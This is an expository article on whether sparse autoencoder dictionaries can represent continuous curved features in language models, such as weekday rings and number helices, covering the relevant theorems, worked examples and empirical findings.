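# Whether sparse feature decompositions can capture continuous representations in neural networks

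## Directions, curves and three meanings of "capture"

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which properties of its input a trained neural network represents and how the network computes with them. The field's most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained dictionary that rewrites the network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each direction and give it a name, such as "French text" or "Golden Gate Bridge".

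Sparse feature decompositions work well enough for properties that are simply present or absent. Days of the week and numbers are harder because their values have an order, and in several language models the internal states for these values appear to lie along rings, helices and other curves. Whether a finite list of directions can capture a curve depends partly on the networks and partly on which of at least three meanings of "capture" is intended.

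### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, and that vector is the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the activation is a running sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write it as

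$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a^l$ is the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and $m^l$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. In "The train leaves on Wednesday at", the vector at "Wednesday" starts out as little more than the word itself. An attention layer may then add something about trains, and the original content stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

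If layers communicate by adding vectors, it is natural to suppose that the content of an activation is additive too. The linear representation hypothesis makes this precise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it for properties $j$ with directions $w_j$ and strengths $\rho_j$ on an input $t$:

$$x(t) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(t)\, w_j$$

In this picture, a French sentence that mentions a dog has an activation close to the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction. If the sentence is more about dogs, its activation has a larger component along the "dog" direction.

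The hypothesis contains two claims, which Chris Olah distinguished in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal research bulletin. The first is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets stronger. The second is that every feature is one-dimensional. The distinction matters for curves because a ring can satisfy the first claim and violate the second. Olah considers the first claim much deeper. He writes that interpretability would have to start over if that claim were false, whereas most existing work could adapt to features with more than one dimension.

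The list of directions has to be so long because networks appear to represent many more properties than their spaces have dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the hypothesis that the directions overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two properties that are each 0 or 1 and share a single number, $x = f_1 - f_2$. Reading a positive $x$ as the first property and a negative $x$ as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each occurs independently with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ this readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each property, while the best purely linear readout accounts for half, however rare the properties are.

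Three non-negative features can be represented in a plane by directions 120° apart. If only one is active, its value can be recovered exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, and sparse autoencoders exploit this sparsity.

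### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so no entry of the code is ever negative. The code is much longer than the activation, and most of its entries are zero on any given input. Each entry $z_i$ belongs to one column $D_i$ of the decoder matrix, a direction of unit length in activation space. The pair of them, a direction and the number that says how strongly it is active, is a latent. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make the following loss small over many activations:

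$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the entries of $z$ times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The directions must have unit length because training could otherwise make the penalty almost zero by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match.

This version is called L1, after the norm in the penalty. The penalty falls when an active latent becomes weaker, even if the same latents stay active, so the trained dictionary systematically underestimates magnitudes. The TopK version has no such penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ directly controls the number of active latents. For instance, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used $k$ = 64, 128 and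 256 on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

The word "latent" is deliberate, because a feature is a property that the network itself represents, and it takes evidence to show whether a given latent corresponds to one. Some dictionaries have up to 16 million latents for GPT-4, but Shi and colleagues treat such figures as sizes that the researchers chose. They cite a warning in the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

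An SAE describes the network's state at one layer but not the computation between layers. A transcoder uses nearly the same equations to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that its latents can stand in for the layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct influence of latent $i$ on the input to a later active latent $j$ is the product $z_i\,(D_i \cdot E_j)$, where $E_j$ is the later encoder's row for latent $j$. Only $z_i$ varies with the prompt, since $D_i \cdot E_j$ depends only on the transcoders' weights. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, builds a "replacement model" in this way for an 18-layer language model. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph is a diagram of the influences for a single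 prompt.

For example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In the paper's graph, latents for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line feed latents for the distance to the line's end. The distance latents and latents for the planned next word then feed latents that predict a line break.

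Attribution graphs have two gaps that affect how far one can trust them. Their error nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, without explaining it, and the original method holds attention patterns fixed without explaining them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features.

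### A ring and a helix

A week makes the simplest curve. Number the days $d = 0$ to $6$ from Monday, and let $u$ and $v$ be two perpendicular directions of unit length. An ideal weekday ring with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ is

$$x(d) = \mu + r\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)u + \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)v\right]$$

Each day is about 51.4° from the one before, and Sunday is next to Monday. Real activations come fairly close to this spacing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured gaps of 44° to 60° between consecutive days in Llama-3.1-8B.

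*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found weekday rings in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar SAE latents. It also proposed a test for whether a feature like the ring can legitimately be treated as two one-dimensional features, here one along $u$ and one along $v$. The paper defines a multidimensional feature as a function that assigns a vector of several numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some shift and rotation of the axes splits it either into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The paper's example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and its example of parts that never occur together is a list of dog breeds, of which a text mentions one at a time.

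A full ring can't be split in either way. Its coordinates are not independent, because fixing the coordinate along $u$ leaves at most two possible values along $v$, whichever way the axes are rotated. Nor does a large part of the ring lie on a single axis, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Engels and colleagues therefore revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation is still a sparse sum, but each term can be a point in its own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another.

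Numbers have a more elaborate curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who tested their account by intervening on three language models as they added, model the activation for a whole number $a$ from 0 to 99 as

$$x(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

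The matrix $C$ places these nine quantities in activation space. The first grows steadily with the number. The other eight form pairs that trace four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 37 and 47 both end in 7, so they sit at the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 (at 252° on the last of these). They differ only in the steady term and in their position on the circle of period 100. The paper calls the shape a generalized helix because it has four periods, while an ordinary helix has one.

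Both curves have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the day or the integer, is enough to locate a point on them. (The usual count leaves out a feature's intensity, which would add a dimension.) The ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole curve. It is two for the ring and, provided that $C$ keeps the nine quantities distinct, nine for the helix, or eight if only integers are considered, since the sine of period 2 is zero at every integer.

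Measured curves have a less definite ambient dimension. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for each count of characters in a line, from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions held 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. A threshold above 95% would have required more dimensions. They suggest that a network bends a one-dimensional quantity through several dimensions because a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful, and a single straight line would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

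Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds, a term with a strict meaning in geometry. Bhalla and colleagues admit that their use of it is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### What it would mean to capture one

In the weakest sense, an SAE captures a curve if it reconstructs it, meaning that its output $\hat{x}$ stays close to $x$ at every point of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues point out that such an SAE cannot have lost the curve's shape, because the shape is still in the output. They are concerned with whether the dictionary organises the shape in a way that anyone can use.

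The second sense is therefore that one identifiable unit holds the curve. Bhalla and colleagues give a definition. An SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ to within $\varepsilon$ if there is one fixed set $S$ of latents, no larger than a small budget tied to the manifold's ambient dimension, such that

$$\left\|x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\right\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on } \mathcal{M}$$

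Compact capture means that a small, fixed set of latents represents every point on the curve. The same few latents must represent both Monday and Thursday, and only their strengths may change as the point moves.

The ring shows how much these two senses can differ. If the ring is centred at the origin with radius 1, one possible dictionary has four latents, pointing along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$ (both signs are needed because a latent cannot have negative strength). Tuesday is reconstructed exactly by the latent along $u$ at strength 0.62 and the latent along $v$ at strength 0.78, and every other point on the ring works similarly. Together the four latents span the plane of the ring, so finding all four means finding the whole object.

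A dictionary could instead have seven latents, each pointing at one day. On Tuesday only the Tuesday latent is active, at strength 1, and the reconstruction is again exact. Points between days can also be reconstructed. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, for example, those two latents are each active at strength 0.55. This dictionary meets the first standard perfectly but fails the second, because no small group of latents is in use all the way round the circle. A researcher looking through the list finds seven separate entries labelled with the names of days. The angles between the seven directions still preserve the order of the days, but researchers can see that order only if they already know which seven latents to pick out of many thousands.

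The training objective favours the second dictionary. The L1 penalty for Tuesday is 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40 with the four latents and 1.00 with a latent of its own. Under TopK, the four latents use two of the $k$ places for Tuesday instead of one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that the sparsity penalty discourages spanning the ring with two latents, so a dictionary is likely to learn many latents within the same plane.

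Bhalla and colleagues call it tiling when different latents cover different stretches of a manifold. The seven-day dictionary is close to shattering, the extreme form of tiling, in which the sets of latents active on different stretches hardly overlap. Bhalla and colleagues call it dilution when many partly redundant latents are active at each point and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

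The third meaning of "capture" concerns the model's computation. Suppose a model correctly answers what day comes two days after Monday. It might rotate the point on the ring by two steps, about 103°, using the same rotation for any starting day. Or it might use a table with one entry for each combination of starting day and number of days to add, which is 49 entries for seven days and shifts of zero to six. Both explanations predict the same answers, but they describe different internal computations and so predict different effects from an intervention, such as moving the activation to a point between two days.

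Success in the first two senses does not establish success in the third. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The scale distinguishes the claim that a reconstruction can replace the original activation without changing the model's behaviour from the claim that someone has identified the true directions. The top level requires that the account predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others in which a model represents a cyclic concept on a circle but does the calculation without using the circle.

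### Three answers

Gurnee and colleagues make the clearest case that groups of ordinary latents are enough. They call features and geometry dual, meaning that one can describe the model's count of characters either as a family of discrete latents, each active over a range of counts, or as movement along a curve. Ten latents, with two or three active at a time, closely rebuild the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. The latents act as local coordinates on the curve. Olah had similarly suggested in 2024 that one can probably understand any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones.

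Even if the two descriptions are equivalent, as this view holds, a dictionary breaks the model into a great many small pieces and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". A geometric description reduces this complexity when someone can write down the curve explicitly. But that takes a lot of a researcher's time and is straightforward only for variables the researcher already knows to look for, whereas a dictionary finds candidates without that prior knowledge.

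Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability should treat geometric objects, and not only directions, as its basic units. They consider grouping latents after training a workaround, though the best method now available. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of the standard SAE, which ties each latent to one direction. The L1 penalty then rewards extra directions inside a subspace that a basis already spans. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that in vision models each dictionary entry should be a block, a group of directions that switch on or off together. Researchers modelling vision used a similar idea around 2000. They learned features from natural images that were subspaces, and these reproduced a property of cells in the visual cortex that single directions had missed.

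Gupta and colleagues question whether there is a curve to capture. Researchers observe seven clusters of activations, one for each weekday, and draw a smooth curve through them, interpolating between the clusters. Gupta and colleagues call it the continuous manifold assumption to suppose that the interpolated points also represent something, perhaps Tuesday evening or uncertainty between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah had suggested that a representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lying between those two days would support continuity. Gupta and colleagues looked for such evidence and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

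If they are right, the dictionary with one latent for each day has not fragmented the representation, and its seven latents are close to a correct inventory, although they do not show how the days are arranged. Their experiments cover only weekdays. They ask for similar tests on other proposed manifolds, and results from a ring of seven days may well be a poor guide to a curve that represents 150 character counts.

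## What the mathematics allows: how many directions a curve needs

A finite dictionary can represent the infinitely many points on a continuous curve, and it often needs few directions to do so. The number depends mostly on how many latents may be active at once and on whether the feature is a curve or fills the subspace around it.

### The circle, worked by hand

The arithmetic in this example is basic trigonometry and is not taken from a paper. If points lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin and only one latent can be active, the best reconstruction of a point is its projection onto the nearest direction. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$ and the remaining error is $\sin\varphi$. An error of at most 0.1 requires $\varphi \le 5.74°$, so each direction covers an arc of 11.48° and the full circle needs 32 directions. An error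 of at most 0.01 requires 315 directions.

With two active latents, three directions 120° apart reconstruct the whole circle exactly. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions, and suitable amounts of those two add up to it. (Two directions are too few, because latents cannot be negative and non-negative amounts of two directions reach only the wedge between them.) If neighbouring directions are an angle $\alpha$ apart and the point lies $\theta$ past one of them, the strengths are

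$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta)}{\sin\alpha}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\alpha}$$

A second active latent therefore cuts the dictionary from 32 directions to three and removes the error as well.

Adding directions beyond the third can't improve a reconstruction that is already perfect, but it does lower the L1 penalty, which is proportional to $z_1 + z_2$. This sum is 1 when the point lies on a direction and rises to $1/\cos(\alpha/2)$ halfway between two neighboring directions separated by an angle $\alpha$.

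| Directions | Sum of strengths halfway between two | Average sum around the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

The sum cannot fall below 1, so most of the reduction comes from the first few added directions. Going from three directions to eight cuts the average penalty by about 36%, and going from eight to 32 cuts it by another 5%. In a real dictionary, the circle shares a fixed number of latents with thousands of other features, so at some point an extra latent reduces the penalty more when used for another feature. The L1 penalty therefore favours more directions than the minimum but doesn't determine how many.

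### The L1 preference in higher dimensions

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the same preference exists in any space of two or more dimensions. Their feature has values spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace (a circle when $d = 2$). They start with a dictionary of $d$ perpendicular directions, which already span the subspace, and ask whether adding one more direction inside it would lower the loss. They give every input its best possible code and, unlike a standard SAE, allow negative strengths.

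If $\lambda$ is smaller than $t/\sqrt{d}$, the extra direction always lowers the loss unless it lies along an existing direction. This is because the L1 penalty shrinks the strengths in the code. When the directions are perpendicular, the best code sets each strength $\lambda$ below its true size. On inputs that use all $d$ directions, this leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along each one, and these errors add up to a vector that points diagonally between the directions.

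Using a small amount $a$ of a new unit direction with coordinates $c_1, \dots, c_d$ adds $\lambda a$ to the penalty. On inputs whose coordinates have the same signs as the direction's, it reduces the error term by about $\lambda a(|c_1| + \dots + |c_d|)$. That sum is greater than 1 unless the direction lies along one of the axes, so any other new direction reduces the error term by more than it adds to the penalty.

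For example, on the unit circle with $\lambda = 0.1$, the point halfway between two perpendicular directions has a true strength of 0.707 along each. The best code using these directions gives each a strength of 0.607, and the loss (half the squared error plus the penalty) is 0.131. A new direction through the point can replace both at a strength of 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.095.

Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary of fixed size, to which no direction can be added. They start with the perpendicular directions and spare copies of them, then turn one copy towards the diagonal. Even an arbitrarily small turn lowers the loss, so a compact solution with spare latents is not even a local minimum. However, their setting contains only one feature, so the spare latents have nothing else to represent. The proof shows that the L1 penalty favours additional directions, but not how strongly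 it does so when features compete for latents.

### When fewer latents are active than the feature has dimensions

The circle needed many directions only when a single latent had to do all the work. The paper's other main theorem generalises this case. Suppose that a feature lies in a subspace of $d$ dimensions and that at most $k$ latents may be active for it. Let $N$ be the smallest number of directions such that every value of the feature at length $t$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of a combination of at most $k$ of them. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, then for small enough $\varepsilon$

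$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ perpendicular directions reconstruct everything exactly. Combinations may again include negative amounts. Since an SAE has fewer options than that, the lower bound holds for it too.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. The points of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of this subspace form a thin band whose area is proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions has at most $kN^k$ such subspaces, and their bands must together cover a patch of the sphere with a fixed area. So $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

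For the circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, which matches the tenfold increase from 32 to 315 directions. The growth is much steeper in higher dimensions. For a feature that fills six dimensions, each tenfold reduction in error multiplies the bound by 100,000 with one active latent, by 100 with two and by 10 with three. With six active latents, six directions are enough for zero error.

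Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several features and some noise by adding an allowance for both to $\varepsilon$. In that version, $k$ counts all the active latents, including those for other features. A TopK dictionary with $k = 64$ can use two latents for each of 32 planar features. The bound therefore matters for a ring only if other features use so many of the latents that the ring gets just one, fewer than its $d = 2$ directions.

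### Why the steep growth does not apply to a helix

The bound also requires what the paper calls local richness, meaning that the feature's values at length $t$ must include a whole patch of the sphere of that radius in the feature's subspace. A ring centred at the origin of its plane meets this condition because a sphere in two dimensions is a ring. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix does not meet it, because the helix is a one-parameter curve in a nine-dimensional subspace, where the sphere is an eight-dimensional surface. The curve covers none of that surface's area, even if all its points have the same length.

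If a curve is cut into pieces of length $2\varepsilon$ and one direction points at the middle of each piece, every point on the curve is within $\varepsilon$ of some direction. The number of directions this construction uses is the curve's length divided by $2\varepsilon$, rounded up, whatever the ambient dimension. For the unit circle at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it uses 32. If two latents may be active at once, they can follow the straight chord between neighbouring points, and on a smooth curve the chord's error falls with the square of the spacing.

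A tenfold reduction in error therefore takes about 10 times as many directions with one active latent, and about 3.2 times as many with two. For a feature that filled all nine dimensions, the bound would grow by a factor of 100 million with one active latent and about 3,200 with two. The paper's abstract claims that a feature can require exponentially many directions as its dimension grows. This is true of features that fill their subspace, which a helix does not.

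Dalili and Mahdavi also compared the bound with real activations. They took 726 SAE reconstructions of time-related content in GPT-2, which need ten dimensions for 90% of their variance, and approximated each one by a multiple of the best single direction among $N$ time-related decoder directions. The largest relative error fell slowly as $N$ grew. This would be expected for $d = 10$ and $k = 1$, because each halving of the error multiplies the bound by 512. But the directions came from an SAE that was not trained to cover the data as well as possible with one latent at a time. A better set might have reduced the error much faster, so the comparison is weak evidence that this content is rich in the theorem's sense.

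If a feature has only finitely many values, the number of directions stops growing altogether. The helix model describes the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a dictionary with one direction for each number reconstructs all 100 points exactly with one active latent, just as the seven-day dictionary does for the weekdays. The demand for ever more directions comes entirely from the points in between, and so it depends on the question that Gupta and colleagues raised about whether the model uses those points. (In practice the activation for "37" varies with its context, so each value is a small cloud and not a single point, and some error remains.)

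### Several curves in one activation

A real activation contains many features at once. To describe this, Bhalla and colleagues use a model that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_1, \mathcal{M}_2, \dots$ is a long list of manifolds, each inside its own flat subspace, and $A$ is the short list of those active on a given input. The activation for "Tuesday" in a French sentence about a 2 p.m. meeting might be a point on a weekday ring, plus a point on a time-of-day ring, plus some amount of a "French" direction. If every manifold is a ray (a single direction with variable strength), the model reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the dimensions of the subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the activation space. Bhalla and colleagues use this model because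 it is definite enough to prove things about, and they emphasise that they are not claiming neural networks satisfy it.

Adding directions together keeps their number manageable. A dictionary with seven directions for the days and 24 for the hours can cover all 168 combinations with 31 directions, because the decoder can add any day to any hour.

Some dictionaries have points in activation space as entries, rather than directions, and reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of a few nearby points. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such a dictionary can't separate the two rings. If the rings lie in perpendicular subspaces, every point of the hour ring is at least $r$ from the origin, and the dictionary represents the combined activations to within $\varepsilon$, then every entry lies at least $r - \varepsilon$ from the weekday ring. The dictionary would need an entry near each of the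 168 combinations of weekday and hour, and no entry would stand for Tuesday alone. The paper therefore concentrates on dictionaries of directions.

### When a small group of latents is enough

The subspace recovery theorem gives conditions under which compact capture happens. Write $d$ again for the ambient dimension of the manifold, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, so that a small $\mu$ means that all the directions are nearly perpendicular. The theorem requires that

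- some set of exactly $d$ directions in the dictionary spans the manifold's subspace;
- $\mu < 1/(2d-1)$;
- the SAE reconstructs every point of the manifold with a small error.

An idealised procedure using this dictionary can capture the manifold with those $d$ latents, to within a constant multiple of the error. As the point moves along the curve, the strengths of the latents change continuously and trace out its shape. The number of latents depends on the ambient dimension, not the intrinsic one: two for a circle, three for an ordinary helix and four for a torus in the form Bhalla and colleagues use.

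The condition on $\mu$ is strict. It requires every pair of directions to be more than 70.5° apart (ignoring sign) if the curve lies in a plane, and more than 86.6° apart for the nine-dimensional number helix. Published dictionaries do not meet it. Dalili and Mahdavi examined an SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on Mistral 7B, and found clusters of more than three decoder directions linked by cosines of at least 0.5. The limit is 0.33 for a plane and lower for curves that span more dimensions. However, the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it could still capture a curve compactly.

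Such failures are likely because the L1 penalty rewards extra directions inside a manifold's subspace. Suppose a dictionary contains $d$ perpendicular directions that span the subspace, and training adds one more inside it. The new direction's squared coordinates add up to 1, so it must have an absolute cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{d}$ with one of the old ones. This is greater than $1/(2d-1)$ for every $d \ge 2$, so a single extra direction breaks the condition under which the theorem guarantees a compact group.

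### The idealised procedure and the trained encoder

For the theorem, Bhalla and colleagues also replace the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, keeping the trained dictionary. This procedure finds the direction that best matches the activation, fits its strength and subtracts the result. It then repeats the search on what is left, refitting all the strengths together each time it adds a direction. When $\mu$ is small enough, classical results guarantee that the procedure selects the right directions.

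A trained encoder computes all the latents in one pass, without such a loop. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem does not bound the difference between the two, which they call the amortization gap.

The gap exists even for the worked circle, the simplest case. With three directions 120° apart and two active latents, each latent's exact strength has a sharp dip at its own direction, where it is 1, and rises to about 1.15 at 30° on either side. A ReLU latent's strength on the circle is a weighted sum of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ plus a constant, which is smooth wherever it is positive, so the encoder cannot produce that dip. It can still reconstruct the circle exactly from these three directions, but only by keeping all three latents active around the whole circle, with strengths $\tfrac{2}{3}(1+\cos(\theta-\theta_i))$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle of direction $i$. These strengths always add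 up to 2, while those of the ideal code add up to 1.65 on average.

Four directions at right angles are an exception, because a ReLU encoder can compute their ideal strengths exactly. These strengths are the positive parts of $\pm\cos\theta$ and $\pm\sin\theta$. With eight directions, each latent's ideal strength has a sharp peak at its own direction, and the encoder can only approximate the ideal code. A good approximation requires the ranges of neighbouring latents to overlap, so that more than two are active at a time. Some of the overlap that researchers see in trained dictionaries may therefore come from the encoder's limits rather than the sparsity penalty.

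The sign restriction causes a second mismatch. The theorem's $d$ latents can have negative strengths, but an ordinary SAE's latents are non-negative, so it needs at least three of them to reconstruct a ring centred at the origin with directions in the ring's plane. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so such an SAE never meets the theorem's conditions.

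### Capture, shattering and dilution

Given that exact compact capture is hard to guarantee, one needs a way to tell which solution a dictionary has found. Bhalla and colleagues base their definitions on which latents are on together. For each latent $a$, let $s_a$ be $+1$ when it is on and $-1$ when it is off. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\,s_a s_b + \sum_a h_a s_a\Big)$$

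$h_a$ accounts for how often latent $a$ is on overall. The coupling $J_{ab}$ is positive if, given all the other latents, $a$ and $b$ tend to be on together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Counting how often two latents are on together would be misleading, because a latent that is nearly always on coincides with all the others. For a group $G$ of latents that may represent a manifold, $\rho(G)$ is the average sign of the couplings over all pairs in the group, and ranges from $-1$ to $+1$.

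In compact capture, the group is about as large as the manifold's ambient dimension and $\rho$ is close to $+1$. In shattering, the group is much larger and $\rho$ is close to $-1$, because each latent switches off as the next switches on. The size of the group then depends on the curve's length, not on how many dimensions it spans. In dilution, the group is also much larger than the ambient dimension, but $\rho$ is near zero. Several latents are on at every point, and each is positively coupled to latents on the same stretch of the curve and negatively coupled to those on distant stretches.

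Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the worst case for interpretability. Latents that always appear together, or consistently exclude each other, form a recognisable group in the couplings. A mixture of the two is much harder to identify, even though the reconstruction may be just as good.

These definitions are somewhat awkward for non-negative latents. The four latents along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$ describe a ring compactly, but the latents for $u$ and $-u$ are never on together, and neither are those for $v$ and $-v$. The other four pairs are positively coupled. This makes $\rho$ about 0.33, which counts as capture or dilution depending on the threshold. The measure is more reliable for large groups, where the number of latents alone rules out compact capture.

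### What the theorems leave open

The theory is much tidier when each feature is a single direction. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a list, with non-negative strengths. They also assume that every combination of $K$ directions occurs with enough variety, and that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. Under these conditions, the list is the only dictionary of its size that reconstructs the activations exactly with $K$ active latents, and any smaller dictionary that reconstructs them exactly needs at least $2K$ active latents on some input. They also prove that dictionaries too small to hold the whole list recover its most common directions, as long as their loss is within a constant factor of the best possible.

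A ring breaks the condition about cancelling, because any three directions in a plane have some combination that equals zero. For directions 120° apart, equal amounts of each sum to zero. The dictionary is also not unique, since rotating all three directions by the same angle gives another dictionary that reconstructs the ring equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this kind of freedom could explain why SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different latents.

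But this can't be the case for most latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. We would expect this if most features were single directions, though a minority of latents could still divide up curves in ways that vary between dictionaries.

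None of these results predicts which solution training will find. The recovery theorem assumes the dictionary already contains the right $d$ directions, the L1 theorem assumes every input gets its best possible code, and Peng and colleagues assume a nearly optimal loss. In practice, gradient descent adjusts an encoder and a decoder together and can stop at a solution far from the best one.

The gap is widest for TopK. Dalili and Mahdavi state that their L1 result does not establish any preference for extra directions under TopK, possibly because TopK does not penalize activation strengths. With ideal codes, three, four and eight directions all reconstruct the circle exactly using two active latents, and without that penalty nothing favors one number of directions over another. If only one of the $k$ active latents is available for the circle, every additional direction reduces the error and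 tiling is the better solution. The number available depends on what else is in the activation, so both situations may occur in the same TopK dictionary on different inputs.

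## What trained dictionaries do with curves in language models

No theorem predicts how training will divide a curve among latents, so researchers have to train dictionaries and examine the results. In early work on this, Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for features of more than one dimension in language models, not to test the SAEs themselves.

### Finding rings by grouping latents

If an SAE spreads many latents over one plane, some of them must point in similar directions. Groups of latents with similar decoder directions are therefore candidates for multidimensional features. The search has three steps:

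1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Run many activations through the SAE with every latent outside one group set to zero, and discard the activations on which no latent in the group is active. Each remaining output is the part of an activation that this group reconstructs.
3. Plot the outputs along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Then look for a shape or apply a statistical test.

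For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of an existing SAE using a standard clustering algorithm set to produce 1,000 groups. Their own SAE for Mistral 7B had too many latents for that algorithm, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each set of latents still connected as a group.

| Model and layer | Latents | Groups | Groups inspected by eye | Structures found |
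|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | about 25,000 | 1,000 | about 500 | weekdays, months, years of the 20th century |
| Mistral 7B, layer 8 | 65,536 | about 2,700 | about 2,000 | weekdays, months |

In both models the days and the months lie around a ring in calendar order, and in GPT-2 the years do too. The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first measures how strongly the group is active. Stronger activations lie further from the centre, so the shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring. The Mistral rings also contain other words, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

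These rings are now a standard example of what single directions miss, but an SAE revealed them without labels for days or any built-in assumption of a circle. The reconstructions from one group of latents preserved the ring, so the dictionaries did well in the first sense of "capture".

The dictionaries did less well in the second sense. The ring became one identifiable unit only after a separate clustering step and extensive inspection of plots. The clustering also depends on a suitable threshold, since a low threshold merges nearly all the Mistral latents into a single group and a high one leaves each latent in its own group. The weekday group appears across a fairly wide range of thresholds in between.

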